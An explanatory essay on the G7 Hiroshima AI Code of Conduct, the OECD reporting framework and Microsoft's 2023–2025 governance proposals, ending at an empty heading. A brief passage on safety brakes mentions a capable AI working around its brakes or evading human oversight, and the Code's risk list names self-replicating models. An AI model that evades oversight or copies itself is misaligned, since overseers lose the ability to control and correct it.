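# Microsoft's On the Issues blog and the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI

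## The G7 code, the OECD reporting framework and Microsoft's policy blog

The Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Code) is a voluntary list of eleven actions for developers of the most capable AI systems. The G7 governments agreed to it on 30 October 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run the reporting framework, a public questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. Microsoft asked for an international code earlier in 2023 and filed a report under the framework in 2025. It has set out its views on AI governance in On the Issues, its public policy blog.

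### From the Hiroshima summit to the Code

The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty and cannot make law. Its presidency rotates among the members each year, and the country holding it hosts the summit and steers the agenda. Japan held the presidency in 2023 and Italy in 2024.

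When G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, ChatGPT had been public for about six months. In a statement quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, they saw a need to "immediately take stock" of generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. They told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, and hold discussions by the end of the year, suggesting topics including copyright, transparency and disinformation. The stocktaking was done through a questionnaire to G7 governments, and the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports the results.

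By September the work focused more on a code for developers, which the G7 digital ministers (2023) called "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" because the technology was improving so fast. They listed ten possible principles. The October texts have an eleventh, on training data, personal data and intellectual property, which the ministers had said they would continue to consider.

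On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and the Code, and called on developers to commit to applying the Code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2024) recount in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that the ministers endorsed a wider policy package on 1 December. The package consists of the principles, the Code, an analysis of risks and opportunities, and a programme of joint projects.

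The two October documents are easy to confuse because they share their eleven headings and much of their wording. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* are short and cover everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. The Code is for developers and adds detail. Under the first principle, for example, developers should test their systems, and the Code lists risks to test for. In one place the Code is less demanding than the principles. The principles call for "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while the Code lists transparency as one of several data measures that a developer "could" take.

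### The eleven actions

In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, governments call on developers to do the following:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with both internal and independent external testing. This includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.
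2. Watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and give outsiders ways to report them, such as bounties.
3. Publish reports on every significant new release, covering its capabilities, its limits, its proper uses and the results of safety evaluations.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academics.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and train staff to follow them.
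6. Invest in security against intruders and disloyal insiders. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, need particular protection, because anyone who copies them has the model.
7. Where it is technically feasible, help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce safety, security and societal risks.
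9. Give priority to AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property, including copyrighted material.

The first action is the most specific. Its list of risks begins with help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and with offensive hacking. Next come systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, privacy violations, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or an entire field of activity.

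Under the Code, developers should not build or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the text contains no measure of "substantial" and no test result that would oblige a developer to stop. Most of the actions include qualifiers such as "as appropriate", and all the actions apply in proportion to risk, which the developer usually judges. Two companies could therefore follow the Code in good faith while doing very different amounts of work.

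### What "voluntary" means

Any organisation may endorse the Code, including companies, universities, charities and public bodies. The document has no signature page and names nobody to receive an endorsement, so a company that commits to it is in effect making a promise to the public. Some sentences are worded as obligations ("organizations commit to devote attention to the following risks"), but they do not bind organisations that have not endorsed the text, and those that have face no complaints procedure or penalty.

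The governments meant the Code partly as a stopgap. They asked organisations to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and they left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way. Organisations remain subject to ordinary law. If a G7 country wrote some of the actions into statute, the legal consequences of a breach there would come from the statute rather than the Code.

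Japan has also gathered support for the process outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as a voluntary framework of countries that support the spirit of the process. The group grew from 49 countries and regions at its launch to 66 by March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group.

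### How the reporting framework came about

In the Code, the governments promised to work on "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. Under Italy's presidency, the industry and technology ministers of the G7 (2024) met in Trento on 15 March 2024 and pledged to develop, with the OECD's support, ways of monitoring organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code. A G7 working group then asked the OECD to develop them.

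The OECD drew on a task force of 17 organisations, which it names in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Microsoft was a member, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral AI. Research institutes and SaferAI, a French non-profit, also took part. Several of the companies whose conduct the framework would cover therefore helped design it. This probably made the questions easier for companies to answer, and may also have made them less probing.

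A pilot with 20 organisations from ten countries followed in the summer of 2024 and ended on 6 September. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) gives its start date as 19 July, but the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July. The OECD kept the answers confidential to encourage candour. Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the Code. Fourteen wanted fewer repetitive questions, twelve wanted clearer instructions, and nine asked for explanations of terms such as "advanced AI systems" and "unreasonable risks". Four worried that they might have to disclose commercially sensitive information.

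The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, including Microsoft, had already pledged to complete it, and the OECD (2025) invited the first reports by 15 April. It published the first 19 reports that spring.

### The first version of the questionnaire

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each corresponding to particular actions in the Code. The OECD replaced it with version 2.0 in May 2026 (OECD, 2026).

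| Section | Actions in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 |
| Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 |
| Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 |
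| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 |

Nearly all the questions are open-ended, with a blank box for the answer. Only one, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, is strictly yes or no. Many others begin "Does your organization", but respondents can decide how much to add.

The questionnaire is in some ways vaguer than the Code. Its first question is how the organisation defines different types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Pilot participants had wanted that term, among others, explained, but the questionnaire leaves respondents to define it. The questionnaire also covers only some of the dangers listed under the Code's first action. It includes questions on bias, privacy and disinformation, but none of the 39 questions mentions biological or chemical weapons, offensive hacking or self-replicating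 models, so a developer could answer them all without addressing those dangers.

To be eligible, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. It does not have to build frontier models. The first 19 organisations to report included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

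Under the rules in the OECD's list of frequently asked questions, organisations must answer every question and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes each report in full. Its staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not assess or verify the substance. Anyone who wants to know whether the answers are true has to find out independently. This is a thin form of monitoring for a scheme whose stated purpose is to monitor how organisations apply the Code.

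Organisations that commit to the Code and complete the questionnaire are listed on an OECD web page under the "HAIP Brand" (Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It may remove an organisation that is ineligible, fails to report for more than a year, ignores a request for further information, gives inaccurate information or acts out of line with its own report. Removal is the scheme's only sanction, and the OECD judges an organisation's conduct against its report rather than the Code, so a company that candidly described weak practices and kept to them would give no grounds for removal.

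Some organizations have not kept to the yearly reporting schedule. SoftBank and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks each filed a report in April 2025, but neither had a second one on the OECD's public list in November 2026.

The fullest outside assessment of the first round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two Washington organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people in the field and interviewed some of them. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some covered company-wide practice while others also included material on particular models, which makes them hard to compare. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify", and most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.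 Bogen and colleagues still saw value in the reporting, partly because writing a report can lead a company to find gaps in its own procedures.

### On the Issues

Microsoft decides what to publish on its On the Issues blog and when, whereas a report to the OECD has to cover topics that somebody else chose. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, writes for the blog, as do policy staff and executives responsible for particular subjects. They use it to set out the company's positions on law, regulation and public affairs, and posts carry their authors' names and job titles. In the summer of 2025, posts covered subjects as varied as European accessibility law, breast cancer screening and the giraffes of Tanzania.

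Microsoft has a separate EU policy blog for European legislation and its dealings with the EU institutions. The two blogs overlap, since Smith and the company's head of European government affairs have both written about European matters for On the Issues. Statements on the EU blog also come from Microsoft, but they are not part of the On the Issues record.

Posts also introduce longer works, including books on AI governance and annual reports. In June 2025, for example, *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) introduced the company's second yearly account of how it builds and releases AI. Teresa Hutson leads Microsoft's Trusted Technology Group and Natasha Crampton is the company's chief responsible AI officer. The detail is in a separate document, Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), which has chapters on how the company identifies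 and measures risks and how it decides whether to release a model. Microsoft's answers to the OECD's 39 questions are published separately on the OECD's site.

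## What Microsoft asked of an international code in 2023

Microsoft's requests to the G7 grew out of a policy paper that dealt mainly with national law. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), subtitled "A Blueprint for the Future", came out on 25 May, a few days after the Hiroshima summit. Brad Smith wrote the foreword, which also ran on On the Issues that day as Smith's *How Do We Best Govern AI?*

### The May blueprint

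The blueprint has five points. Governments should build on existing safety frameworks, require safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure, and write separate rules for applications, models and datacentres. Companies and governments should make AI more transparent and give academics access to it, and they should work together on the social problems it brings.

Safety brakes would apply to a narrow class of systems, such as AI that runs an electricity grid or directs city traffic. A government would decide which systems to include. Developers would have to build a mechanism into each system to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off, and the system's operators would have to test that mechanism. The systems would run only in licensed datacentres, whose operators could step in if a system's own controls failed.

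Microsoft raised the objection that a system more capable than people might work around its brakes. It replied that outside experts had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and had found their ability to do so insufficient. That reply applied only to the models of early 2023, and Microsoft accepted that testing had to continue.

The licensing proposal was more contentious. A week earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed the idea, along with a new regulator to run the scheme. Developers would give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have staff and outsiders test each model before release. Microsoft suggested using the computing power spent on training to decide which models needed a licence, at least until the relevant capabilities could be defined. Datacentres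 that tested or ran these models would also need licences.

IBM opposed a new regulator and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI, because they already understood their own industries (CNN, 2023). Microsoft had a commercial interest in licensing. It ran datacentres of the kind it wanted governments to license, and a large company can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a small rival can. Under the blueprint, an infrastructure operator could qualify with its own facilities and would not have to rent from a big cloud company, which partly addresses this concern.

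In the blueprint, Microsoft also argued that licensing should provide "a footing for international cooperation". It reasoned that anyone with access to a model's weights can easily move them to another country, so a licence that applied in only one country would offer limited protection.

### The code Smith described in June

A month later, on 29 June, Smith described what an international code should contain in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023), a post for Microsoft's EU policy blog. He spoke on the same subject in Brussels that day. The Microsoft page that lists his On the Issues posts has no entry for that date, so the company's most specific account of the code it wanted is not part of the On the Issues record.

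The EU was then negotiating its AI Act. Smith argued that a voluntary code could serve until the Act and similar laws took effect, and could give governments and companies shared principles to work towards. He wanted India and Indonesia to take part alongside the G7 and the EU.

He mentioned a plan by the EU and the United States to draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI, and the G7 leaders' promise in Hiroshima to advance discussions on AI governance and interoperability. He then offered Microsoft's full support for "such a voluntary code". The G7 passage he quoted did not mention a code, but a few paragraphs later he referred to a "G7 code".

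Smith wanted the code to do the following:

- build on the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI;
- give regulated developers a way to attest that their systems were safe, measured against internationally agreed standards;
- provide for mutual recognition, so that a system approved in one jurisdiction would not need a second approval in the next.

He also said that safety brakes, licensing for highly capable models and obligations on AI infrastructure should all be "key elements" of the code. He suggested considering a database of high-risk systems, like the one planned in the EU.

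Smith described the code as something that "signatory nation states agree to incorporate into their national systems". This seems to explain how a voluntary code could include licensing, which makes little sense if developers can ignore it. Governments would choose whether to sign, and those that did would bind companies through national law. On this reading, he was asking for something closer to an informal treaty than to a list of good practices for companies.

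Smith's evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September, published by On the Issues as *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), fits that reading. He asked Congress for much the same measures: safety brakes, licensed infrastructure and a licensing regime under an independent body. He said that voluntary commitments were a strong foundation, but that the country also needed laws.

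### The aviation analogy

Smith's model for mutual recognition was civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common safety standards. He wrote in June that these standards let an aircraft fly between Brussels and New York without being refitted in mid-flight.

ICAO's standards rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, to which almost every country belongs. The convention requires an aircraft that flies abroad to carry a certificate of airworthiness, issued by the country where it is registered rather than by ICAO. Other countries must accept the certificate as long as the rules behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. National authorities can ground an aircraft that has no certificate. This mutual recognition depends on the treaty obligation and on each country having an authority that makes binding decisions.

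A voluntary code for companies provides neither. If a developer attests to the safety of its own system, a regulator abroad can recognise only the developer's own claim.

The comparison with aviation is also technically weak. Aviation authorities have detailed tests for airworthiness, whereas Microsoft conceded in the May blueprint that nobody had yet defined the capabilities that should bring a model under a licence. It also wrote that developers can often identify and test for real-world harms only in a particular application. An aircraft is the same machine wherever it lands, but a language model approved in Brussels might go into a medical product in one country and a toy in another. Regulators there would learn little about either product from the original approval.

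The analogy illustrates where Smith hoped the rules would end up, but it does not show that a voluntary code could deliver mutual recognition by itself. He suggested that some high-risk systems could require new international agencies modelled on ICAO, and a code that governments wrote into national law could be a step in that direction.

Microsoft used the comparison again that October at the Internet Governance Forum in Japan, where its speaker named ICAO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models, according to Digital Watch's *Evolving AI, evolving governance* (2023), a machine-generated account of the session. The climate panel assesses research and doesn't set safety standards, so it would be a model for quite different work from ICAO's.

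### The October post on Japan

On 5 October, On the Issues published *Advancing AI governance in Japan*, a post aimed at the country running the G7 talks. Smith praised Japan's "impressive leadership" of the Hiroshima AI Process and predicted that many countries would look to its example on AI regulation. He repeated the aviation analogy, this time using a flight from Tokyo, and still wanted a system certified as safe in one jurisdiction to qualify as safe in another.

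But he no longer said what a G7 code should contain. In the post, he mentioned safety brakes only as one of the blueprint's five points and did not mention licensing or attestation. A reader who followed Microsoft only through On the Issues would have learned that it supported the G7's work, but not that it had wanted the G7 to agree on licences.

The post was the foreword to a version of Microsoft's *Governing AI* written for Japan, which repeats much of the licensing proposal word for word. Microsoft added material on Japan, including a 2022 economic security law that covers fourteen critical infrastructure sectors. It also described the Japanese government's plan to issue new AI guidelines by the end of the year. Microsoft recommended a licensing regime and a new regulator while the government was drafting those guidelines.

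Smith also misstated the G7's progress in the post. He wrote that the ministers' September statement had "endorsed a code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI systems". In that statement, dated 7 September, the ministers endorsed "developing a code of conduct" and committed to prepare one for their leaders to discuss. Smith was probably just summarizing loosely, since the ministers did use the word "endorse", but his wording gave the impression that the G7 had settled on a code more than three weeks before it did.

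### The requests and the adopted Code

The Code that the G7 adopted on 30 October contains little of what Smith had asked for in June.

| Smith's request | What the Code contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the OECD's AI principles | A statement that it builds on them | Met |
| Let developers attest to safety against agreed standards | Encouragement of self-assessment, public reporting and work on standards, but no attestation | Partly met |
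| Provide mutual recognition | Nothing; jurisdictions may implement the actions in their own ways | Absent |
| Require safety brakes in critical infrastructure | Testing for risks to critical infrastructure, but no call for an override | Absent |
| License highly capable models | Nothing | Absent |
| Place duties on AI infrastructure | Security measures for developers' servers and model weights, but no licences for datacentres | Partly met |
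| Consider a database of high-risk systems | Public reports on significant new releases, but no database | Absent |

The one request that the Code meets in full, to build on the OECD's AI principles, is poor evidence of Microsoft's influence. The G7 ministers had reaffirmed in September that their approach was based on the OECD's recommendation on AI, and the OECD was already helping them with the work. They would very likely have built on its principles without Microsoft's prompting.

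The attestation in the OECD's later reporting framework falls short of what Smith wanted because it covers only the truth of a company's answers, which can be accurate even if the system they describe is unsafe.

Much of the gap comes from the kind of document the G7 chose to write. Smith had described an agreement among states, while the Code is a list of actions for organisations. Companies cannot issue licences or oblige a foreign regulator to accept an approval. The governments could have added promises on these points, but they mainly promised to work on monitoring tools.

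Microsoft had already made similar voluntary commitments at the White House in July, and Smith summarised them in his Senate evidence. They included red-teaming, sharing information about risks, guarding against insider threats, rewarding outsiders who find vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated content and publishing the limits of models. Eight of the Code's eleven actions closely match these commitments. The Code goes further mainly on published governance policies and on the handling of training data, personal data and intellectual property.

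The Code therefore asked less of Microsoft than the company had requested from the G7. This counts against the suspicion that Microsoft backed a voluntary code to avoid binding rules, because it was requesting such rules at the same time. A sceptic could reply that a company risks little by requesting licences that governments are unlikely to introduce, and the 2023 documents do not establish Microsoft's motive.

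### The day of adoption

No On the Issues post or other Microsoft statement about the Code's adoption has been found. Smith did mention the G7 that day, in a tweet about President Biden's executive order on AI. The White House (2023) included the tweet in a collection of favourable comments. Smith called the order "another critical step forward" and said it complemented international efforts through the Hiroshima process, but he did not mention the Code.

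Inflection AI, a much smaller developer than Microsoft, devoted a statement to the Code. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* reproduces the headings of all eleven actions and declares, "we support them all". The company valued the Code chiefly because it extended commitments like those made at the White House beyond the United States. Since the Code has no signature page, a public statement was the clearest way to endorse it. The statement was also easy to make, because Inflection set itself no deadlines and offered no way to check what it did.

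Microsoft's apparent silence is weak evidence of indifference. The executive order came out on the same day, and the British government was about to host an international summit on AI safety. In July, Microsoft had also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders said they would support the Hiroshima process, according to Access Partnership's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic launch industry body for advanced AI*.

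Even so, the Code had little effect on how Microsoft talked about an international code in the following months. On 7 February 2024 Amanda Craig, a senior public policy director in its Office of Responsible AI, appeared before a Canadian parliamentary committee. She described a focus on "the effort to define" a global standard or code of conduct through the G7 (openparliament.ca, 2024). The Code was already three months old, though she may have been thinking of the monitoring arrangements, which the G7 had yet to design.

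## How Microsoft presented the Code in 2024 as a basis for compatible national rules

Microsoft's fullest argument for the Code is in a 2024 book, *Global Governance*, which presents the Code as a foundation for compatible national laws. Smith and Crampton introduced the book in an On the Issues post of the same title on 17 May 2024. The post lists the book's main conclusions and introduces the outside experts who contributed, but it does not mention the Code, the G7 or the Hiroshima AI Process.

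The book began with a workshop that Microsoft held in October 2023, the month the G7 adopted the Code. The guests had studied or worked in international bodies such as ICAO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They wrote the case studies, and Microsoft wrote the opening chapter, which contains its policy proposals.

In 2023, Smith relied heavily on the comparison with aviation. In the book, Microsoft now asks which jobs international bodies do and which of those jobs AI needs, rather than looking for a single model. It also acknowledges that ICAO depends on bilateral agreements and national authorities to enforce its standards.

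### Layers, outcomes and functions

Microsoft divides AI governance into three layers. Companies develop technical standards, with input from academics and civil society. Governments build domestic regulation on those standards. International agreements and institutions deal with problems that cross borders. The Code belongs to the international layer, although companies apply it.

At that level Microsoft wants three outcomes:

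- **Globally significant risk governance:** countries work together on the most severe dangers, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons.
- **Regulatory interoperability:** national rules are compatible enough for one set of practices to satisfy several of them.
- **Inclusive progress:** people around the world can help to develop AI and benefit from it.

Four functions are supposed to produce these outcomes. Microsoft took them from the case studies, which also cover the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and several financial bodies. These include the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for threats to the financial system, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

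| Function | Outcomes it mainly serves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and manage the gravest risks | Risk governance | IAEA, FSB |
| Set common standards and codes of conduct, and help countries apply them consistently | Interoperability, risk governance | ICAO, IAEA, FATF, FSB, Basel Committee on bank supervision |
| Build scientific consensus on risks and safety practices | All three | IPCC |
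| Widen access to computing, models and skills | Inclusive progress, interoperability | CERN, IAEA |

The Code comes under the second function, and Microsoft discusses it mainly as a way to make national rules interoperable. Like the Code, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is not based on a treaty, but Microsoft considers its peer review system effective, especially when countries that fall short suffer commercial and reputational harm. The Code may therefore be weakened less by having no treaty than by having no consequences for those who fall short of it.

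### From a shared code to mutual recognition

Microsoft argues that small differences between national AI rules can be costly, even when governments want much the same thing, because companies often build AI systems from components that come from several countries and offer them to customers in many more.

The book contains a good example, although Microsoft uses it in a different section. Both the EU and the United States identified the most capable models by the amount of computation used in training. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations and the US government set its at 10²⁶, so a model needed ten times as much computation to reach the US threshold.

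To prevent such differences, governments would first need a shared text. They had already endorsed broad principles from the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and the Code added a list of actions. Microsoft also pointed to a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024, and read it as a sign that countries well beyond the G7 supported the Code's approach.

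Two countries can write the same action from the Code into law and still require different things. Both might require external testing, for instance, but one might accept a consultant's report while the other insists on a government laboratory. Microsoft therefore wanted guidance on what each action involves. It also wanted agreement on "artifacts", the documents a company would use to show that it had done the work, and suggested common templates for them.

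Microsoft expected much of the alignment between national rules to come through the reporting framework that the OECD had just begun to design. Companies would describe publicly how they applied the Code, and regulators could borrow the framework's definitions and documents when they worked out the details of their own rules. Microsoft argued that governments would find it harder to retrofit national policy to an international approach than to start from a common reference point. It therefore wanted a pilot in 2024 so that the framework would be ready to inform national rules, particularly the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI.

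The OECD launched the framework too late for the executive order, which President Trump had revoked a few weeks earlier, in January 2025. The AI Act was already law, but the EU was still drafting the codes of practice that would fill in some of its detail. The framework's first version also contained undefined terms and open-ended questions, so it gave regulators a list of topics but little of the detailed guidance that Microsoft had hoped for.

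The last step is mutual recognition, about which Microsoft had become more cautious. In June 2023 Smith wanted the code itself to provide for it. In the book, Microsoft wrote only that the reporting framework "could also serve to support" national efforts toward mutual recognition. It cited a provision of the AI Act that lets the EU rely on assessment bodies in another country if they meet the Act's requirements and the EU has an agreement with that country.

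That provision needs both an outside assessor and a formal agreement between governments, and the reporting framework supplies neither. The reports could help regulators compare what they expect from developers, but they could not replace an assessment.

### The gaps Microsoft named

Microsoft acknowledged that the Code's actions "need to be further defined", and that jurisdictions might otherwise interpret them differently. It also noted that standards did not yet exist for all of them. Outside auditors could already certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but experts take years to negotiate such standards. Microsoft proposed relying on guidance on good practice until the missing standards were ready.

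Microsoft called the science of evaluating AI "unsettled", a harder problem that better drafting would not solve. Without agreed ways to measure a dangerous capability, a regulator cannot tell whether two companies' test results are comparable, and has little reason to accept a test that another country approved. Several countries were setting up AI safety institutes, government bodies to study and test advanced models. Microsoft expected these institutes to improve the methods, after which the OECD and its partners could revise the guidance.

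Microsoft also wanted more countries to take part. It suggested that the OECD work with the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on projects to apply the Code, and bring together more partners to keep improving the reporting framework.

### Other instruments for the gravest risks

The Code's first action covers chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking. But in the book, Microsoft proposed a separate system for those dangers and for the risk that people might lose control of AI. The system would rely on governments and be partly compulsory.

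The safety institutes would first agree on which capabilities made a model dangerous enough to need special treatment. A developer would have to notify its home government before training such a model, and governments would share this information under an international agreement. As a check, cloud companies and other providers of computing power would ask the developer for proof that it had given notice, and tell their own government when a customer used a very large amount of computing power. Governments could then compare the two sets of reports to find developers that had not given notice. Microsoft took the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to track large transactions.

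Stricter controls would follow once the institutes had developed safety standards. Developers would need approval from their home government or an accredited assessor, and other countries could recognise that approval. Computing providers would need a licence, which would depend on their security and whether they checked their customers. Mutual recognition has a firmer basis in this plan than under the Code, because a foreign regulator would rely on an official decision made against common tests.

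The focus on computing providers was probably a small change in practice from Microsoft's earlier position. Before the British AI safety summit in 2023, Microsoft supported "a globally coordinated licensing regime" for the most capable models. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates that statement to 26 October, four days before the G7 adopted the Code. The 2024 plan uses the word "licence" for the computing provider, but the developer would still need permission.

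The plan has weaknesses, some of which Microsoft mentioned. The amount of computing power used in training does not directly show whether a model is dangerous, and the thresholds would need revision as developers learned to train models more efficiently. Reporting on customers also raises questions of privacy and national sovereignty. Cloud companies such as Microsoft would be monitoring AI developers, some of which compete with them.

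Microsoft's presentations separated codes of conduct from notification and licensing. In *Responsible AI at Microsoft*, Hickin (2024) listed codes of conduct under regulatory interoperability, and notification and licensing under risk governance. The separation was incomplete, because Microsoft also wrote in the book that common codes and standards help countries manage severe risks. But it did not propose relying on a voluntary code alone to manage those risks.

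### The September edition

On 23 September 2024, Smith and Crampton (2024) reissued the post, *Global governance*, with an updated edition of the book. According to an editor's note, the changes came from more than a dozen discussions held since May. Participants had asked for policy to be based on stronger science, particularly where policymakers had acted ahead of the evidence. Some had suggested drawing lessons from the pharmaceutical and cybersecurity industries. The note also describes a prominent role for the United Nations in building scientific understanding and consensus.

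That emphasis probably had something to do with the UN General Assembly, which was meeting that month. Three days earlier, in a post about the session, Microsoft (2024) had mentioned the book alongside its calls for "interoperability and inclusive progress".

The editor's note does not mention the Code, notification or licensing. Nothing in it suggests that Microsoft had changed its mind about any of them, though a three-paragraph note could easily leave out smaller revisions. The call for better science is relevant to the Code because it concerns the same weakness in evaluation that Microsoft had identified in May.

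### How closely the Code matches national rules

Habuka and Socol de la Osa tested part of Microsoft's argument by comparing the Code with laws, proposals and guidance in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found a large overlap and concluded that the Code could serve as a common reference for all five.

They describe two ways this could happen. In the first, companies might follow the Code because they expect regulation, or write it into their contracts, and courts might consider it when deciding who is liable for harm. In the second, governments could cite the Code in their own rules or copy its content. Japan had already put the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI into its guidelines for business, and the EU could use the Code in the codes of practice under its AI Act. Canada could have used it in its proposed AI law, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary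 session ended in January 2025.

The overlap is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for interoperability than it may seem. The Code is so general that most serious AI policies will resemble it, and much of the non-EU material in the comparison is voluntary.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote that the Code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and noted that even the term "advanced AI systems" has no clear definition. They had also become slightly more cautious about its influence. In *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of the study published by the Washington think tank CSIS, they stated that the Code has significant practical influence. In the 2025 article, they wrote that such documents "can" have it.

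Some of their remedies resemble Microsoft's, such as a shared glossary and standard formats for transparency reports and incident information. Other remedies would demand more of companies, including certification of high-risk systems, repeated audits and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. They also suggested that G7 governments discuss shifting the burden of proof in claims for damages. Microsoft's proposals for making the Code work across borders include neither compulsory audits nor redress.

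### Who gains from uniform rules

Microsoft sells AI in many countries and would save money if one compliance programme satisfied all of them, and more if the common rules were light. Its 2025 transparency report gives some support to the suspicion that it has a commercial motive. The report lists the book among Microsoft's efforts to build coherent governance that would "help accelerate adoption" and let organisations use AI across borders. Other companies share the interest. Business at OECD, which represents companies' views to the organisation, called the reporting framework a "promising potential tool for driving coherent global AI governance".

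Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, similarly criticised the voluntary commitments that AI companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes her as calling it "problematic" that companies determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. She wanted regulation, and institutions that could set limits from the point of view of the people affected. The Code also leaves most of these judgements to developers, though she was not discussing it. If regulators used company reports as their reference point, practices the companies chose for themselves could become the legal standard.

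Microsoft replies that others would gain too. It says large companies could spend more on safety if they spent less on redundant or inconsistent requirements, and small companies could enter foreign markets that they might otherwise find too difficult. Its example is BeeOdiversity, a Belgian start-up that collects pollen from bees and uses laboratory analysis and AI to detect more than 500 pesticides and heavy metals. The company has advised farmers in Oregon, European water utilities and a brewer's operations in South Africa.

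The point about small companies is plausible, because understanding a foreign law costs a firm of ten people about as much as it costs one of ten thousand. But BeeOdiversity is a poor example, because it was already working on three continents and Microsoft did not identify any rule that had held it back. It also appears to use AI rather than develop the advanced systems that the Code covers. A company that saves on compliance may spend the money on better safety testing, but it may equally spend it on something else, and Microsoft offered no evidence either way.

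The objection is stronger against light rules than against uniform ones. Common rules can be strict, as they are in aviation, and Microsoft asked for compulsory notification and licensing in the same book. But those measures would apply to a small number of developers and computing providers. For the far larger range of other AI products, the case for interoperability supports making rules compatible but leaves open how strict they should be.

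## Microsoft's 2025 report and the revised framework of 2026

Microsoft kept its pledge to report in the framework's first round. Every other company listed in Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) did the same except Amazon, which filed in October 2025.

In February 2025, after leading Microsoft's delegation to the AI Action Summit in Paris, Crampton had explained the company's interest on LinkedIn rather than On the Issues. Her post, *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, argued that norms for governing AI had developed faster than a shared understanding of how to apply them. She wrote that reports from leading developers would help build "a common and centralized body of evidence", and called the framework a step toward "streamlined expectations for reporting across borders". This hope was narrower than Microsoft's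 in 2024, when it wanted regulators to borrow the framework's definitions and documents for their own rules.

### What Microsoft reported

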